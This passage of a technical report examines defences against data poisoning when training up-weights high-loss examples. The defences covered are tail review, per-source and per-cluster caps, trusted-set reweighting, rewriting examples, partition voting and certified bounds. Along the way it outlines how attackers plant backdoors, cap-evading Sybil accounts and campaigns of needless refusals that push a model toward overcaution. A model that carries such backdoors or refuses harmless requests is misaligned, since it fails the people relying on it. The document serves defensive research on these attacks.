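Wrong rejections do disproportionate harm because they remove some of the worst genuine failures. A second reviewer whose mistakes are independent of the first's reduces one type of error but increases the other. If either reviewer can reject an example, misses fall to 1% but wrong rejections rise to almost 10%. If both must reject it, wrong rejections fall to 0.25% but misses rise to 19%. It is better to let doubtful examples keep their normal share of the weight than to delete them. Even if all 20 planted examples were kept this way, they would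 have only 0.2% of the weight.

The tail changes as the model learns, so one review isn't enough. If 20 new examples enter at each of nine later checks, the reviewer reads 180 more. The developer should record each decision instead of reviewing the whole tail again at every check. If each review wrongly rejects 5% of genuine failures, a genuine failure has only a 60% chance of surviving ten separate reviews. The failures that are hardest for the model to learn would face the most reviews, because they stay in the tail longest. New examples can keep their normal weight until someone approves them.

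Reviewers can't check new responses this way as fast as each round of RLHF produces them. Instead, they can check the prompts that repeatedly lead to low scores and the comparisons used to train the reward model.

Reviewing the tail removes only the extra weight that the attacker's examples would receive. Poisoned examples with ordinary losses fall outside the tail and may still install a backdoor if the trainer combines the tail objective with an ordinary average. Reviewers may also approve examples that do harm only in combination. For example, they may attribute each of 30 needless refusals on the same political subject to a cautious annotator, although together the refusals suggest a campaign.

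### Caps on sources and clusters

A developer can limit what any one contributor gains by adding a constraint to the worst-case reweighting that defines the CVaR. Each weight qᵢ still has a maximum of 1/(αN), but the weights of all examples from one source now can't exceed a cap c in total:

sum of qᵢ over the examples from one source ≤ c

As before, the trainer assigns weight to examples in order from highest loss to lowest, but it skips a source's remaining examples once that source reaches its cap. With the cap c at 2%, an account that planted all 20 examples gets 2% of the weight instead of 20%, and it can't get more by submitting more examples. To hold a share s of the weight, the attacker needs at least s/c sources. At a 2% cap, that is 10 sources for a fifth of the weight and 25 for half.

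The cap also limits how far one source can distort the measured risk. If no loss can exceed B, altering every example from one source changes the capped CVaR by at most cB, or 0.4 when B is 20. Without the cap, a source that supplied 100 of the 10,000 examples could raise the CVaR to 20.

An attacker can defeat this defence with false identities, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. An attacker who opens ten accounts and submits two examples from each regains the full 20%. If accounts are free, this takes a few minutes. If each account requires an identity check that costs $100 to defeat, the 25 accounts needed to supply half the tail cost at least $2,500. Caps therefore suit data from contractors and verified annotators better than anonymous feedback or web pages, although someone who infiltrates a contractor can use its whole allowance.

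Caps can also reduce the weight of genuine failures. Suppose a trusted team of testers found 60 of the 80 genuine failures in the tail, and different people found the other 20. A 2% cap on every source would leave the testers and the attacker's single account with 2% of the weight each. The other 20 failures would keep 20%, and the remaining 76% would go to milder examples. The developer can avoid this by setting a higher cap for sources that have proved reliable.

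A cap on clusters of similar examples doesn't depend on who submitted them. It would stop the attack in which 102 copies of one prompt have contradictory answers, even if each copy came from a different account. The attacker can respond by varying the wording, and requests that share only a short trigger phrase may not end up in the same cluster. Under Rapid Response, all 1,000 variants of a reported jailbreak should count towards the cap of the person who submitted the original.

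### Weights from a small trusted dataset

Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, argued that the conflict between methods for wrong labels and methods for rare classes has no well-defined solution without some data that the trainer can trust. Their method chooses weights in each training step as follows:

1. The trainer draws a batch of training examples and a batch of trusted ones.
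2. For each training example, the trainer calculates whether a small update on it would lower the loss on the trusted batch.
3. Examples that would raise the trusted loss get no weight. The others get weight in proportion to how much they would lower it.
4. The trainer scales the weights to add up to 1 and updates the model.

To a first approximation, the weight of an example with gradient gᵢ is proportional to

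max(0, g_trusted · gᵢ)

where g_trusted is the average gradient of the trusted batch. The product is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. Training takes about three times as long as usual.

Ren and colleagues tested using trusted data to weight training examples on CIFAR-10 photographs with 40% label noise. When the wrong labels were random, the method raised accuracy from 68.0% with ordinary training to 86.9%, but random weights achieved 86.1%, so the trusted data added little. When all the wrong labels named the same class, which is closer to what an attacker might do, accuracy was 59.5% with ordinary training, 69.5% with random weights and 86.7% with the trusted-data method, which used only ten trusted images per class.

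The more recent method by Jo and colleagues also relies on trusted examples. Neither group tested its method against an attacker who knows what the trusted set contains.

A trusted set is least likely to include the cases that tail emphasis is meant to protect. If a type of harm makes up 0.1% of cases, a random set of 200 has an 82% chance of containing none. The set would need about 3,000 cases to have a 95% chance of including even one. When the set has no example of a harm, training examples about that harm may get little or no weight, unless learning from them also helps with harms that the set does cover. Developers can add examples of rare harms to the set, but only harms they already know about.

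The trusted set needs helpful answers to harmless requests as well as refusals. A planted harmful answer pushes the model in the opposite direction from trusted refusals and gets no weight, but a planted refusal of a harmless request may push it in the same direction as those refusals. Because the weights in a batch add up to 1, a single example that agrees with the trusted data could get all the weight in a batch of 100. A safer rule might use the trusted set only to remove extra weight from examples that clearly conflict with it. Examples of unfamiliar dangers would then keep their weight, but so would planted examples on unfamiliar subjects.

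### Rewriting examples before training

Another defence changes the text of the examples but not their weights. In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) use a language model to rewrite every training example and remove malicious content. For each example, their system finds the three most similar texts in a collection of harmless texts and gives them to the model as a guide.

They tested five backdoor attacks on four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each dataset had 800 examples, half of them poisoned. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 74.6% of the time on average. Rewriting the data reduced the rate to 40.2% without the harmless texts and to 30.7% with them. The best defence that didn't rewrite the data reduced the rate to 49.0%.

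They also tried an attack without triggers, in which 100 of 5,000 examples were malicious. The table shows how often the resulting models complied with harmful requests.

| Model | Before the attack | No defence | Simple paraphrasing | Rewriting with harmless texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.7% | 57.2% | 57.5% | 25.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.2% | 70.9% | 58.0% | 30.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.3% | 76.2% | 58.8% | 34.5% |
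| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.1% | 72.0% | 73.3% | 33.4% |

Paraphrasing helped much more against the backdoors, cutting their average success rate to 41.0%, perhaps because it often altered the triggers. Even the best rewriting left the 8-billion-parameter Llama model about 16 times as likely to comply as before the attack. Halloran and Bhatt also prove that harmless reference texts make a harmless rewrite more likely, but they assume most of this conclusion by assuming that such texts make the rewriter more likely to treat its input as harmless.

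Rewriting adds a moderate amount of computing time. In a test with one of the backdoors, it increased the total from 4.7 to 6.5 minutes. At the same speed, a million examples would take nearly a day on one graphics processor. Models fine-tuned on a rewritten general-purpose dataset did as well on standard benchmarks as models fine-tuned on the original.

Rewriting is harder to apply to safety data, because that data has to contain malicious requests. In these experiments, the rewriter's instructions were to remove malicious intent from a query. If it turned a request for a forged prescription into a question about how prescriptions work, and the original refusal stayed attached, the example would teach the model to refuse a harmless question. Rewriting could also erase the unusual wording that makes a jailbreak work. A developer could rewrite only the answers, or only the tail examples that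 a reviewer finds doubtful, but the experiments didn't test either option.

### Guarantees from partitioning and voting

None of these checks guarantees that a given number of planted examples will fail. Levine and Feizi (2020) obtain such a guarantee in *Deep Partition Aggregation* by training many models on separate parts of the data. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on its content. At test time, the final output is the models' most common answer.

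Adding or removing one example changes only one part, and so at most one vote. If that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, the winner's lead shrinks by two. If 80 of 100 models give one answer and 15 give the next most common, 32 or fewer planted examples can't change the result. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the guarantee also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger wouldn't work on a model trained without poison.

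Levine and Feizi could guarantee the result for at least half of the test images against more than 500 planted images among 60,000 handwritten digits, but against only 9 among the 50,000 photographs of CIFAR-10.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* extends the method to language models. To build an agent that chooses software tools, the researchers fine-tuned 500 copies of a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 examples each. In the median test case, an attacker would have to corrupt at least 249 of the 50,000 examples, or 0.5%, to make the agent choose another valid tool call. The agent chose the correct tool 67% of the time, up from 40% without fine-tuning. Running all 500 copies on one processor took 150 seconds per answer instead of 0.3.

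Guarantees were weaker for preference training, with 20 copies of models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. For at least 95% of prompts, the researchers could guarantee that an attacker who corrupted five preference pairs couldn't force the first token of a chosen harmful answer. With nine corrupted pairs, they could guarantee this for between 26% and 55% of prompts. A second round of voting between the two leading answers, a technique from *Run-Off Election* (2023), strengthened a related guarantee that the first token wouldn't change at all. Real attacks succeeded much less often than these guarantees allow. When an attacker corrupted 10% of the preference data, voting cut the success rate from as much as 49% to below 6% in every test.

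This proof extends to loss-dependent weights almost without change. It already assumes that one planted example completely controls its model's vote, so giving that example a hundred times its normal weight can't weaken the guarantee. Levine and Feizi's theorem allows any training method in which each model depends only on the data in its own part, so the developer must calculate the weights separately within each part. If all the models shared one tail threshold, a planted example could move it and affect every vote. The guarantee doesn't cover poison in the pretrained model that all the copies start from.

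Splitting the data makes rare dangers easier to miss. With 100 parts, 20 genuine examples of one harm would reach only about 18 of the models, and the other 82 could outvote them. Each part would have 100 examples, so a 1% tail would be a single example.

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, suggest that this weakness is fundamental. They conjecture that if even the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to get a case right, no defence can tolerate more than roughly N/n poisoned examples in a dataset of N, because above that number a random draw of n examples would usually contain some poison. They prove the conjecture for several simple classification problems.

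Suppose learning to handle a certain request takes 20 relevant examples. If such requests make up half the data, n is about 40, and a set of 10,000 could tolerate about 250 poisoned examples, ignoring constant factors. If they make up 1%, n is about 2,000 and the limit is about 5. The conjecture also implies that anything that helps a model learn from fewer examples can improve its resistance to poison. Wang and colleagues used better data augmentation, which creates altered copies of training images, to double the number of poisoned examples that partitioning could tolerate on CIFAR-10 and triple it on traffic signs. Tail emphasis within each part might also help if it let the models learn rare cases from fewer examples.

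### Bounding every possible training run

Abstract Gradient Training, a method from Sosnin and colleagues, avoids training many models by keeping a lower and an upper limit for every parameter. The limits are wide enough to contain the result of training on any dataset the attacker could produce. At each step, the trainer works out the range of possible gradients, adds the worst effect that n poisoned examples could have, and widens the limits to match. If every model within the final limits gives the same answer to an input, the attack can't change that answer. The guarantee assumes that the initial parameters and the order of the data are fixed.

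An example's gradient could be arbitrarily large, so the trainer clips each component of every gradient to between −κ and κ. In a batch of b examples, n planted ones then contribute at most nκ/b to each component of the average gradient.

This usually less than doubles the training time, but the limits can be very loose. On handwritten digits, partitioning gave stronger guarantees in every comparison, but it used 3,000 models. The largest tests of Abstract Gradient Training used small image networks and adjusted only their final layers. On eye scans, the guaranteed accuracy stayed above the model's accuracy before fine-tuning as long as fewer than 600 of the 6,000 labels in each batch were wrong.

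The published formulas give every example equal weight. Under CVaR training, the contribution of n planted examples could rise to nκ/(αb). With n = 20 planted examples, a batch of b = 10,000 and a tail of α = 1%, that is 0.2κ instead of 0.002κ. The planted examples would also displace genuine ones from the tail. Uncertainty about the parameters makes the losses uncertain too, and because the losses decide which examples belong in the tail, the limits would have to allow for every possible tail. Extending the formulas to CVaR looks possible, but the guarantees might quickly become too weak to use. Exponential tilting would be worse, since one planted example could receive nearly all the weight in a batch.

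### Exact worst cases for very small models

Much of the looseness comes from treating each parameter separately. In a test with 128 examples, ten parameters and one flipped label, Sosnin and colleagues found that the simple limits had a total width of 340, while an exact calculation gave 15. The simple method took 2 seconds and the exact one 54 minutes.

The exact calculation uses mixed-integer programming, which searches for the best solution to a problem that includes yes-or-no choices. In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) combine the attacker's choices, every training step and the final test into one such problem. Solving it gives the most damaging attack possible and a proof that no other attack does more harm.

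The researchers trained models with a single linear layer on 80 to 320 examples. On a set of 100 examples, the solver found the exact worst case within an hour for up to five flipped labels. With more flips, it could still give a valid limit on the damage, but not the exact amount. In a regression task where the attacker could alter 50 of 320 labels, the solver found an attack that kept training from converging.

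CVaR weights would fit into this framework, because a yes-or-no variable could record whether each example is in the tail at each step. That would add many variables to a problem that already becomes too hard at six flipped labels, so the method has no prospect of certifying a language model soon. Researchers could still use it on a set of 100 examples to calculate exactly how much damage three flipped labels can do at tail fractions of 100%, 50%, 20% and 10%, a question that experiments on larger models leave open.
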